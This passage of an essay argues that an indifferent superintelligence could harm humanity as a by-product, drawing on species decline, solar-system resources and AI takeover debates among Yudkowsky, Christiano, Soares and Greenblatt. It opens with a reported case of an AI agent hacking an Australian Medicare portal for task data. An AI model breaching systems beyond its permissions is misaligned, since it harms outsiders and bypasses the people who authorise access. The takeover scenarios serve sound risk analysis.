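A small-scale incident shows how an AI can harm outsiders without apparent hostility. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal had information useful for its task, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent meant to hurt anyone.

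OpenAI discovered the breach in a later review and did not notify the Australian government until September. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response.

This is limited evidence about superintelligences. The review covered billions of runs, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data. The agent was also doing a task that people had given it, not following its own curiosity. It may not have been indifferent, since it could have given some weight to other people's rules but misjudged what they allowed. Australia also still had its files after the agent copied them, whereas people can't keep using most of what they need to live, such as land or sunlight, once an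 AI has taken it.

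## What has happened to ants, frogs and other species that humans ignore

Schmidhuber's main evidence that an indifferent superintelligence would be safe is an analogy with animals. He told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. When The Hindu asked him about the Neanderthals, he said that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and that there are still lots of frogs.

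Biologists have counted and weighed enough animals to test this.

### How many ants there are

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combines 489 studies from around the world in which researchers collected ants by standard methods, such as searching a square meter of fallen leaves. It estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or about 2.5 million for every person. These ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals combined but only about a fifth as much as all humans.

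Schmidhuber was therefore off by a factor of about five. He was repeating a popular belief, for which Schultheiss and colleagues found little evidence. One earlier estimate put the total mass of ants slightly above that of humans, but its ant data came from only two studies of rainforests in Southeast Asia, where ants are unusually plentiful. The new estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out underground habitats and northern forests. The error hardly affects his argument, because 20 quadrillion is still a very large number of ants.

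A single count can't show whether ants have become rarer, and nobody counted them before people began to farm. Where they live now gives some hints. Ground traps catch about a sixth as many ants in city parks and other urban green spaces as in savannas, although the catch also depends on how active the ants are. Ants seem to survive in places that people have taken over, but in smaller numbers.

### The state of the world's frogs

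Frogs have done worse. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 40.7 percent of amphibian species are at risk of extinction, compared with 26.5 percent of mammals and 12.9 percent of birds. The estimate comes from an assessment of 8,011 amphibian species, most of them frogs, for the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). This is the latest complete assessment, and the next will run until 2028, according to the Amphibian Specialist Group's *Updated IUCN Red List assessments improve amphibian conservation knowledge across key regions*.

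There may still be lots of frogs, as Schmidhuber said, though nobody knows how many. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) describes the total weight of amphibians as poorly known. Frogs could also be numerous because a few species are common, even while hundreds of others die out. Humanity is only one species, so the fate of individual species is a better guide to its prospects than the total number of frogs.

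Schmidhuber could still point out that most frog species have survived. Biologists have confirmed 37 amphibian extinctions, and the total over the last 150 years could be as high as 222 if every species listed as possibly extinct is gone. Even the higher total is less than 3 percent of the species assessed. But 150 years is a very short time in a forecast that extends to the settlement of the galaxy, and many of the surviving species are still declining.

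Agriculture affects 77 percent of the amphibian species at risk, timber and plant harvesting 53 percent, and roads, buildings and other infrastructure 40 percent. Climate change and disease each affect 29 percent. Most species face several threats at once, and these percentages don't show which threat does the most damage. Luedtke and colleagues also looked for the main cause each time a species moved into a higher risk category.

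| Main cause | Species that moved to higher risk, 1980–2004 | Species that moved to higher risk, 2004–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 281 | 69 |
| Habitat loss | 156 | 112 |
| Climate change | 6 | 119 |
| All other cases, including hunting and collecting | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 482 | 306 |

People who wanted the animals themselves were the main cause in at most 45 of these 788 cases, or less than 6 percent. Most of the disease was chytridiomycosis, a fungal infection that traders in live amphibians have unintentionally helped to spread.

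Being noticed by humans doesn't always help a species either. The desert rain frog became famous through a video of its squeaky distress call, and the Amphibian Specialist Group suspects that more people now want one as a pet. The frog lives on a narrow strip of coast in Namibia and South Africa. Diamond mines and planned energy projects, including one for green hydrogen, could affect up to two-thirds of its range in Namibia within 20 years. The IUCN moved the frog to a higher category of risk in July 2026.

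### Wild mammals and livestock

Schmidhuber's examples leave out wild mammals, which are closer to people in size and needs. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it was before a wave of extinctions that began around 50,000 years ago. People contributed to those extinctions, which wiped out about half of all land mammal species weighing more than 40 kilograms. The prehistoric weight is a rough estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and campaigners for largely ignoring this uncertainty.

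The evidence for recent times is better. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million. Over the same period, the total weight of humans rose by roughly 700 percent.

Humans make up 36 percent of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* gives an uncertain estimate of about 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals, with a range from 13 to 38 million, but even the top of that range would be only a few percent of the weight of all mammals.

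The mammals that have multiplied are the ones people use. Cattle, for example, now outweigh humans in total. Being useful has not given them good lives, but Schmidhuber's analogy measures how many animals are alive, and by that measure wild mammals would have done better if people had found them useful.

Most mammal species still exist, so Schmidhuber could be right that humans won't go extinct as the Neanderthals did. But a species can survive while most of its members die. If the human population fell by the same proportion as the total weight of wild land mammals has, it would shrink by about seven billion, leaving more than a billion people.

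### Harm without hostility

In 2019, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, ranked the causes of nature's decline. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation (such as hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use have done the most damage, as *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* also notes. At sea, fishing has. People have significantly altered about 75 percent of the world's land, mostly for farms, cities and infrastructure, and about a million species are at risk of extinction, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*

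Four of the five causes on the IPBES list mostly harm wildlife as a by-product of something else. The fifth, direct exploitation, is deliberate but doesn't require hostility. The Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that the total mass of marine mammals has fallen from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, largely because of industrial hunting. Whalers wanted oil and meat, and most of them probably didn't want to exterminate whales, just as Schmidhuber doesn't want to exterminate frogs.

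Right after his remark about frogs, he conceded to The Hindu that people have accidentally wiped out many species, some of them unknown. He then said that at least there would be no conflict like the ones in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, where machines wage war on people. But the interviewer had asked about extinction as well as extermination, and extinction can happen by accident. The concession therefore undermines the analogy he had just used to reassure people.

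Some recent additions to the Red List fit his description closely. Artensterben's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* reports that they include four mulgaras, small marsupials from the Australian deserts. Biologists first described three of these as separate species in 2023, more than 50 years after anyone had last collected one. Cats and foxes that settlers brought to Australia are among the main reasons so many of its small mammals have died out.

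### The anthill and the dam

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to argue that a superintelligence could harm humans without hating them. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, he asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. They wouldn't have to hate ants to go ahead, but it would be "too bad for the ants." He urged people not to put humanity in the ants' position.

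The snail *Travunijana tribunicae* lived underground in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the only springs where it was known to live have been under a reservoir since 1967. Artensterben reports that nobody has recorded the snail since then, though a few may survive in groundwater that biologists can't reach.

Hawking and Schmidhuber could both be right about ants. Dams flood anthills, but ants as a whole survive because they live almost everywhere else, while the snail may be extinct because it had nowhere else to live.

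Like ants, people are spread so widely that no single dam could threaten them all. But Schmidhuber expects AIs to rebuild the solar system, and a project of that size could affect everyone at once. Dimming the Sun, for example, would do so.

### Which species people resemble

An ant colony can live in a crack in the pavement, but people need far more room. A person's daily food contains about as much energy as one square meter of land receives in sunlight each day, but producing that food takes much more land because plants store only a small part of the energy and animals that eat the plants lose most of what is stored. Livestock alone occupy 26 percent of the world's land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. That is more than 4,000 square meters per person. People could manage with much less if they ate less meat, but they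 would still need far more land than an ant colony does.

People need fresh water and a climate in which their crops will grow, so an AI that wanted sunlight or cooling water might come into conflict with them long before it did with ants. In these respects, people are more like the large mammals that disappeared as humans spread. Most adults are also in the same weight class as those mammals, above 40 kilograms.

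But people are much more adaptable than a giant sloth. They already live in deserts and in the Arctic, and if they lost their farmland they could grow some food indoors under lamps. Unlike frogs, they could also see a danger coming and ask the AIs to stop. These abilities make extinction less likely, but indoor farms use a lot of electricity, and asking would work only if the AIs had some reason to listen.

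### How superintelligences would differ from people

Humans' treatment of other species could make indifference look safer than it is, because people aren't indifferent to nature. They depend on it for food and clean water, so they have some reason to stop before they ruin it. Machines that run on sunlight would have no use for soil or bees, and might prefer an atmosphere without oxygen, because oxygen corrodes metal.

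Some people also value other species for their own sake. Since 1980, 120 amphibian species have moved to a lower category of risk, and Luedtke and colleagues credit conservation for 63 of them. Nearly all of these improved because people protected their habitat or managed it better. An AI with no concern for humans would not set aside a reserve for them. Humans caused amphibian losses even while making some effort to save the animals.

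Machines might be easier to live with in other ways. They don't need farms for food, and farming is the most common threat to amphibians. A power plant or a data center can stand in a desert that few people use, whereas farmers usually want the same fertile land that other species live on. This helps only as long as the AIs need a small part of Earth, because if they kept building, they would eventually need the farmland too.

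A superintelligence could also be far better than people at avoiding accidents. Nobody could have deliberately protected three species of mulgara that no biologist had identified. An AI would know that humans exist and what they need, and it could probably work out how a new project would affect them before starting it. It could then choose another site or change the design slightly, often without giving up much.

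To avoid harming humans, a superintelligence would need a reason to care how its actions affect them. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea, a lake in Romania fed by warm springs. Biologists collected some of the snails in 2013 and 2014 to breed in captivity, but people pumped out so much groundwater that the lake dried up almost completely in 2014. The breeding failed, and according to Artensterben, the last snail died in June 2016.

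## Whether the resources of space would draw AIs away from Earth

Schmidhuber expects superintelligences to get their energy and raw materials from places where nobody lives. Anyone with high-school physics can check his premise that most resources are in space. Whether AIs would go there and leave Earth alone also depends on what they would have to build first and on which of them would stay. Distance may matter too, as it did for the people whose pumps dried up Lake Pețea, who took the water because it was close by.

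### Sunlight and solid matter

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth's distance d, 149.6 million kilometers from the Sun, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius of 6,371 kilometers. The share of sunlight that hits Earth is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, the same figure Yudkowsky uses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is therefore correct. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* lists the Sun's total output as 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). It reflects about 30 percent of this and absorbs the other 121,000 terawatts.

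Schmidhuber is also right that most matter lies beyond Earth, but the details are less favorable to his forecast. The Sun has 333,000 times the mass of Earth, and the four outer planets together have about 445 times. Most of that mass is hydrogen and helium, and strong gravity makes it hard to remove. Machines need metals, silicon and other solids, and the largest supply of those near the Sun is in the four inner planets. Earth has 51 percent of their combined mass, Venus 41 percent, Mars 5 percent and Mercury 3 percent.

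The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber puts his first robot factories, is tiny by comparison. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018) puts its mass at about 1/2,500 of Earth's, or a thirtieth of the Moon's, based on how its gravity affects the planets in more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft. NASA's *Asteroid Facts* also puts the total mass of all asteroids below the Moon's. The Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has about 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt, which is still only 2 percent of Earth's.

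The asteroid belt contains about 300 million tonnes of material for every person alive. Asteroids have so little gravity that lifting material off them takes hardly any energy. AIs that grew slowly would not run short of material for a very long time.

### Why a machine might prefer space

To keep growing, an AI will eventually have to leave Earth. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, which could double 12 times before coming close to all the sunlight Earth absorbs, but 44 times before reaching the Sun's total output.

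Space also suits machines because some orbits have constant sunlight, and there is no wind, rain or oxygen to damage the equipment. Solar collectors can therefore be extremely thin. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) suggests that the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, stretched over a network of stiffer struts. An AI that wasn't yet sure of winning a conflict with humans could also avoid one by moving to the asteroid belt.

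The cold of space is less useful for cooling computers than it may seem, because a machine in a vacuum can get rid of heat only by radiating it. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square meter. While a computer on Earth that gave off a gigawatt of heat could use a river for cooling, one in space would need a flat radiator of more than a square kilometer at that temperature, even if both sides faced dark space.

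One lasting attraction of very low temperatures is that erasing information could take less energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so in principle it is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300. But the coldest places are far from the Sun, and Neptune gets only about 1/900 as much light per square meter as Earth.

### Data centers in orbit

Companies already want to put AI in orbit, partly for the same reasons. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk expected space to become the cheapest place for AI within 30 to 36 months. Musk said that solar panels are five times as effective there as on the ground, and cheaper to make because they need less glass and no protection from the weather. He also predicted that in five years his rocket company, SpaceX, would launch more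 AI capacity every year than the total operating on Earth.

By his own estimate, this would take about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX made 165 in 2025, which was its record.

The hardware was at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 SpaceX launched a test satellite carrying an AI server from the startup Starcloud, and in January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data center satellites. Google's Project Suncatcher was planning a prototype for as early as 2027. Radiation can damage the chips, and sending huge amounts of data back to the ground is difficult, but Deutsche Bank considered the remaining problems more a matter of engineering than physics. Musk had a financial reason to sound confident, since SpaceX had just merged with his AI company and expected to sell shares to the public.

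The cost of putting a data center in space depends heavily on the launch price. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites for a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $10 billion at $1,000 a kilogram, or $1 billion at $100 a kilogram. On the ground, a gigawatt of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour costs about $440 million a year, so the launches would cost as much as about 23 years of electricity at the higher price and a little over two years at the lower one. These are round numbers for illustration, and they leave out the cost of the satellites.

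Data centers like these would orbit Earth, serve customers on the ground, and depend on factories there for every new chip, so they would not be a departure in Schmidhuber's sense.

### What AIs would have to build on Earth first

Superintelligences would at first depend on Earth, because the mines, power plants, chip factories and launch sites are all there. They would have to use these facilities, and probably add to them, before they could operate anywhere else.

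How much they would have to add depends on the size of the smallest factory that can copy itself from rock and sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit, based on Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying probe. That probe would have needed 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. For their calculations, they assume a 30-gram machine, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak.

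If 500 tonnes is enough, AIs could launch their first factory on a handful of large rockets, and people on Earth would hardly notice the effect. This is a good reply to the worry that AIs would have to industrialize the whole planet before leaving. But a factory that builds superintelligences has to make advanced computer chips, which now requires suppliers in many countries. If nobody can shrink that supply chain, the AIs will need a far larger base on Earth.

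Growth on Earth would continue after the AIs launched a factory into space. While the first machines were copying themselves in the asteroid belt, nearly all the AIs' equipment would still be on the ground, and adding to it would be the quickest way to get more of almost everything, including rockets.

Heat eventually becomes a problem for growth on Earth, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is about 1,200 terawatts, which is 64 times the current energy supply, or six doublings. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7 percent, six doublings would take about 250 years. If AIs doubled their energy use every two years, they would take 12 years.

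To radiate 1 percent more heat, Earth's temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of a percent, because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Starting from an average of 288 kelvin (15°C), that is about 0.7°C.

This simple estimate leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor in warmer air, which traps more heat. The IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates that, with feedbacks included, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm Earth by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square meter, and the waste heat in this example comes to about 2.4. With the same feedbacks, the waste heat would warm Earth by about 1.8°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

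People could live with that, although many would suffer, but they couldn't live with the next few doublings. Fewer than seven doublings from that point, waste heat would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature would be about 69°C even without feedbacks. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) estimates that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1 percent a year. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that with continued growth, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. According to UC San Diego, he meant to show that such growth has to stop, not to predict it.

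Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the sunlight they use would mostly have warmed Earth anyway, but they take up land. If a square meter of land receives 10 million joules of sunlight a day and the panels turn 20 percent of it into electricity, 1,200 terawatts would require 52 million square kilometers, or about a third of the world's land.

These limits give growing AIs a reason to expand into space, as Schmidhuber predicts. But people would reach the limits first, because electronics can work at temperatures that would kill people and their crops. An indifferent AI would move its construction to space once building there became cheaper than on Earth, and this might not happen before people's crops failed.

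### Which planets AIs would take apart first

Once AIs were established in space, they might want more solid material than the asteroids contain. They could use most of a planet's material only if they could lift it out. Removing all the material from a body of uniform density takes 3GM²/5R of energy, where M is the body's mass, R is its radius and G is the gravitational constant. The table compares the results with the Sun's output.

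| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Average energy to remove a kilogram (million joules) | Time the Sun takes to produce the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.012 | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 5.4 | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 0.11 | 7.6 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.82 | 32 | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 1 | 38 | 6.8 days |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,100 | 170 years |
| Sun | 333,000 | 110,000 | 19 million years |

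The true figures are somewhat higher for bodies with dense centers, especially the Sun.

Mercury is an obvious place to start because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Their scenario begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that goes into throwing material off the planet. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and making it into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors then supply energy for lifting more material.

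Under these assumptions, each square meter of collector can lift about a tonne of material a year, enough for more than 130 new square meters. Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four. The five-year delay slows the process more than anything else. By a rough calculation, a 50-year delay would extend the project to about 300 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that intelligent beings could spread between galaxies without breaking any known law of physics, which makes it more puzzling that astronomers have seen no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. They were not predicting that anyone would do this. Their plan assumes that machines can do all the work without human help.

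Earth comes after the other rocky planets in the table. Removing a kilogram from it takes, on average, seven times as much energy as removing a kilogram from Mercury. This difference would not protect Earth for long once a Dyson swarm was in place. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about efficiency, a collector made of material from Earth's surface would take about four months to supply as much energy as was spent on it. A complete swarm could supply enough energy to take the whole planet apart in about seven months.

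AIs that wanted only sunlight might never need to take Earth apart. If the thin film that Armstrong and Sandberg describe were made of iron and surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, its total mass, leaving out the struts, would be about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls it cautious to assume that planets would have to be taken apart, and daring to assume that better materials will make this unnecessary. AIs that wanted the matter itself, for example to store data that they never delete, would have more reason to take Earth, which makes up half of the inner planets' total mass.

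### How a Dyson swarm would change Earth

A swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could ruin Earth while always staying more than 90 million kilometers away from it. If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun and intercepted 1 percent of its light, Earth would receive 1 percent less sunlight and cool by about 0.7°C before feedbacks. If they intercepted 10 percent, Earth would cool by more than 7°C. The last ice age was about 6°C colder than the centuries before industrialization.

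A complete swarm would darken Earth's sky, unless the AIs left a gap for the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth might still be warm, because the swarm would eventually give off the energy it captured as heat. A shell at Mercury's distance would have to be at about 360°C to radiate all of the Sun's power. That is too cool to glow visibly, so Earth would get infrared radiation instead of daylight, and plants can't grow on infrared. If the AIs directed their waste heat away from Earth, the oceans would freeze as well.

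Collectors farther out cause the opposite problem, because they radiate some of their heat back toward the Sun and the inner planets. Peters (2025) concluded in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit. But even a large sphere of this kind would heat Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

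Peters did find a partial version that people could survive. Collectors at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could produce electricity equal to 4 percent of the Sun's output while warming Earth by less than 3°C. He told pv magazine that they would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance, and that the warming is similar to what people are already on course to cause.

This design has drawbacks for an AI that doesn't care about people. It takes 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 54 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Catching the same amount of sunlight at that distance also takes about 30 times the area it would at Mercury's distance, because the light is weaker. But solar cells work badly when they are hot, which is a reason to keep them far from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this problem by using mirrors to focus the light on heat engines. Indifferent AIs would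 choose between these designs for engineering reasons, and the one they chose might not leave people enough light.

### Growing inward

AIs might not need more resources if they could get what they wanted from better computers instead of more of them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes two directions for rapid growth. In an inward explosion, AIs rebuild a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers. People outside soon can't understand what is happening, but they can watch it safely. In an outward explosion, AIs turn more and more matter into computers that are no better than before, and people have to compete for resources with something more intelligent than they are. Hutter expects that people could only flee, and that the machines would eventually expand too fast for anyone to escape.

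He points out that expansion usually takes the easiest route. People used to explore outward, but many now spend their time in virtual worlds, which are easier to reach than the deep sea or space and can be made as interesting as their designers like. An AI might make the same choice, especially if it was content with puzzles it made itself.

In theory, AIs could vastly increase their computing power without leaving Earth by computing more with each kilogram of matter. Schmidhuber's essay in Scientific American cites Hans-Joachim Bremermann's physical limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute. The limit is more than 10²⁰ times Schmidhuber's estimate of what all 10 billion human brains could compute together. By comparison, using the Sun's whole output instead of just the sunlight that reaches Earth would multiply the energy supply by only about two billion. Schmidhuber expects computers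 to take until at least the next century to get near Bremermann's limit. Real machines may never get there, because they would probably overheat long before.

Hutter noted in 2012 that computers were becoming both faster and more numerous, and the same is true of AI hardware today. The Energy Institute lists data centers and AI among the new sources of electricity demand in 2025. When a computer produces more results per joule, its owner has more reason to buy another one. Efficiency alone would therefore not stop a superintelligence from growing outward.

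### Which AIs would stay behind

Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio, which means sending copies. The original program keeps running at the transmitter unless somebody deletes it, so an AI could settle the galaxy without leaving Earth.

Even if some AIs left Earth completely, others would probably take their place, just as animals kept living in the sea after some moved onto land. Because Earth already has factories and power lines, it is one of the best niches in the AI ecologies that Schmidhuber predicts.

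People would also keep building AIs. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI makes an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call it a failure and build another. An AI that left for the asteroid belt would be just as useless to its developer, and even if OpenAI gave up, its competitors would continue. In Yudkowsky's view, only an international treaty could stop developers from eventually building an AI that takes as much as it can.

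The arithmetic supports him as long as developers keep trying. If each new superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of leaving, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one of the first 20 would stay. Developers would also change their methods after each departure to make the next AI more likely to remain. That might produce an obedient AI, which could be good for people, but it could equally produce one that stayed because it wanted Earth's resources for itself.

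AIs that left Earth could later become a danger to the humans still there. In a 1995 WIRED interview, excerpted by Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how this might happen. A company sets up a space research division run entirely by robots, then goes bankrupt, leaving nobody to supervise them. The robots become what he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." They compete to be efficient, evolve quickly, and before long turn all the local material into machines and use all the available sunlight to power them. Moravec thought they would rarely fight each other, since fighting wastes energy and a third robot could eat the pieces. But the humans on Earth, whom the article compares to pampered residents of a retirement community, would have a serious problem.

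How soon AIs would run out of material in the solar system beyond Earth depends on how fast their machines multiplied. If a 500-tonne factory and its descendants doubled in mass every year, they would use up the entire asteroid belt in about 52 years. Another supply with the mass of Earth, 2,500 times that of the belt, would last only about 11 more years. They could not keep up this pace by moving to other stars, because the nearest is more than four light years away. Even if the first machines travelled at almost the speed of light, the population at home would grow nearly twentyfold before they arrived, using material from the solar system.

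WIRED's headline nevertheless explains Moravec's lack of worry by saying that "the robots will love us," not that they will be far away.

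## How much concern for humans would be enough to spare Earth

A superintelligence that loved humans would certainly spare Earth, but much weaker concern might be enough. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving it alone, and even a faint wish to keep people alive might outweigh that loss. An AI without any such wish would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

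### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky argued this last point in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. His example is Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. A superintelligence that left a gap in a Dyson swarm to let light reach Earth would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. He could send a stranger $77 without noticing the loss, but he won't unless he has some reason to want to.

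Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done good. But even if Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more ways than that to spend $77, so he would be very unlikely to choose any particular one.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes only the claim that AIs will leave people alone because the solar system is large. Schmidhuber relies on something close to that claim when he cites the location of resources as a reason not to worry. Yudkowsky sets aside here the separate question of whether AIs will care about people, which he answers pessimistically elsewhere.

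He adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if it took 100 watts to make each watt of food, 1/2,000 of that sunlight would feed everyone.

### The price of waiting

Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would take Earth's energy as well as the Sun's. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that killing people would gain the AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He argued that an AI planning to settle the universe would lose more by waiting than by giving up sunlight. To keep Earth livable, it would mainly have to build more slowly at first, and he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

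By a rough calculation, the delay loses very little of the reachable universe. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. The farthest galaxies a probe could ever reach, even at almost the speed of light, are now about 16 billion light years away, and each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about three parts in 16 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 64 billion.

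Christiano argued that if sparing humans took only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, even tiny preferences for or against people would matter more than those resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He thinks people would collectively pay much more than that to help aliens, for example, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees that sparing Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. But like Yudkowsky, he expects everyone to die if AIs have effectively all the power and neither care about people nor have any outside incentive to keep them alive. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial growth. So the best-known critics of Yudkowsky's pessimism think people might survive because AIs might not be indifferent,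 and they do not defend Schmidhuber's forecast.

### A share of the universe or a fixed amount

A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the universe might be a whole galaxy. If about 5 billion large galaxies are within reach, an AI that delays its expansion by a year loses roughly one of them, with perhaps 100 billion stars. A month's delay loses about 8 billion stars, or one for every person alive. An AI that cared about people, but would rather have one more star than save one more person, would not wait that long to save everyone.

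The reader compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind, in which an AI sets aside a small share of its resources for people however much it acquires. He finds this fairly natural because few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even among those who try to do the most good overall. Another reader doubted that this would apply to a superintelligence, because ignoring absolute amounts looks like a human weakness that would interfere with many other tasks.

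Schmidhuber's formal agent is closer to the fruit buyer. Its designer can add an external penalty for harming people, but the agent then adds that penalty to its intrinsic reward. A penalty equal to a trillion bits of compression progress would protect people only until the agent could learn more than a trillion extra bits by harming them, and there may well be more than that to learn from a galaxy. For the protection to last, the penalty would have to grow with whatever the agent stood to gain. A purely curious AI has no penalty for harming people, so the fact that it would give up little by sparing Earth doesn't protect them at all.

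### Whether slight kindness is likely

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem of giving AIs the goals their designers intend. Christiano thinks an AI could easily pick up slight concern for the civilization that created it, because minds form their preferences in messy ways. He could imagine the chance of this being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

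The two argued about this again in the comments on another of Soares's posts. Christiano pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they use more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, even though they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AIs learn from human writing and train in settings that usually reward kindness to people, so he saw no reason to expect them to be a million times less kind than humans.

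Soares doubted that even humans are kind in the required sense. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just fulfilling its wishes. It also isn't obvious what fulfilling a creature's wishes involves. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Christiano answered that people who want to help someone usually check whether that person would hate the result, and that this is enough to rule out murder. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would preserve existing people, though he expected it to warp them to suit its own preferences.

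Christiano's comparison with humans depends heavily on AIs needing few resources to spare humans. People already spend more than a billionth of their income on protecting wildlife, yet about two-fifths of amphibian species are at risk of extinction. Leaving enough land for all of them would cost far more. If AIs also had to give up a lot to spare humans, human-level kindness might not be enough.

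### Concern for something other than living people

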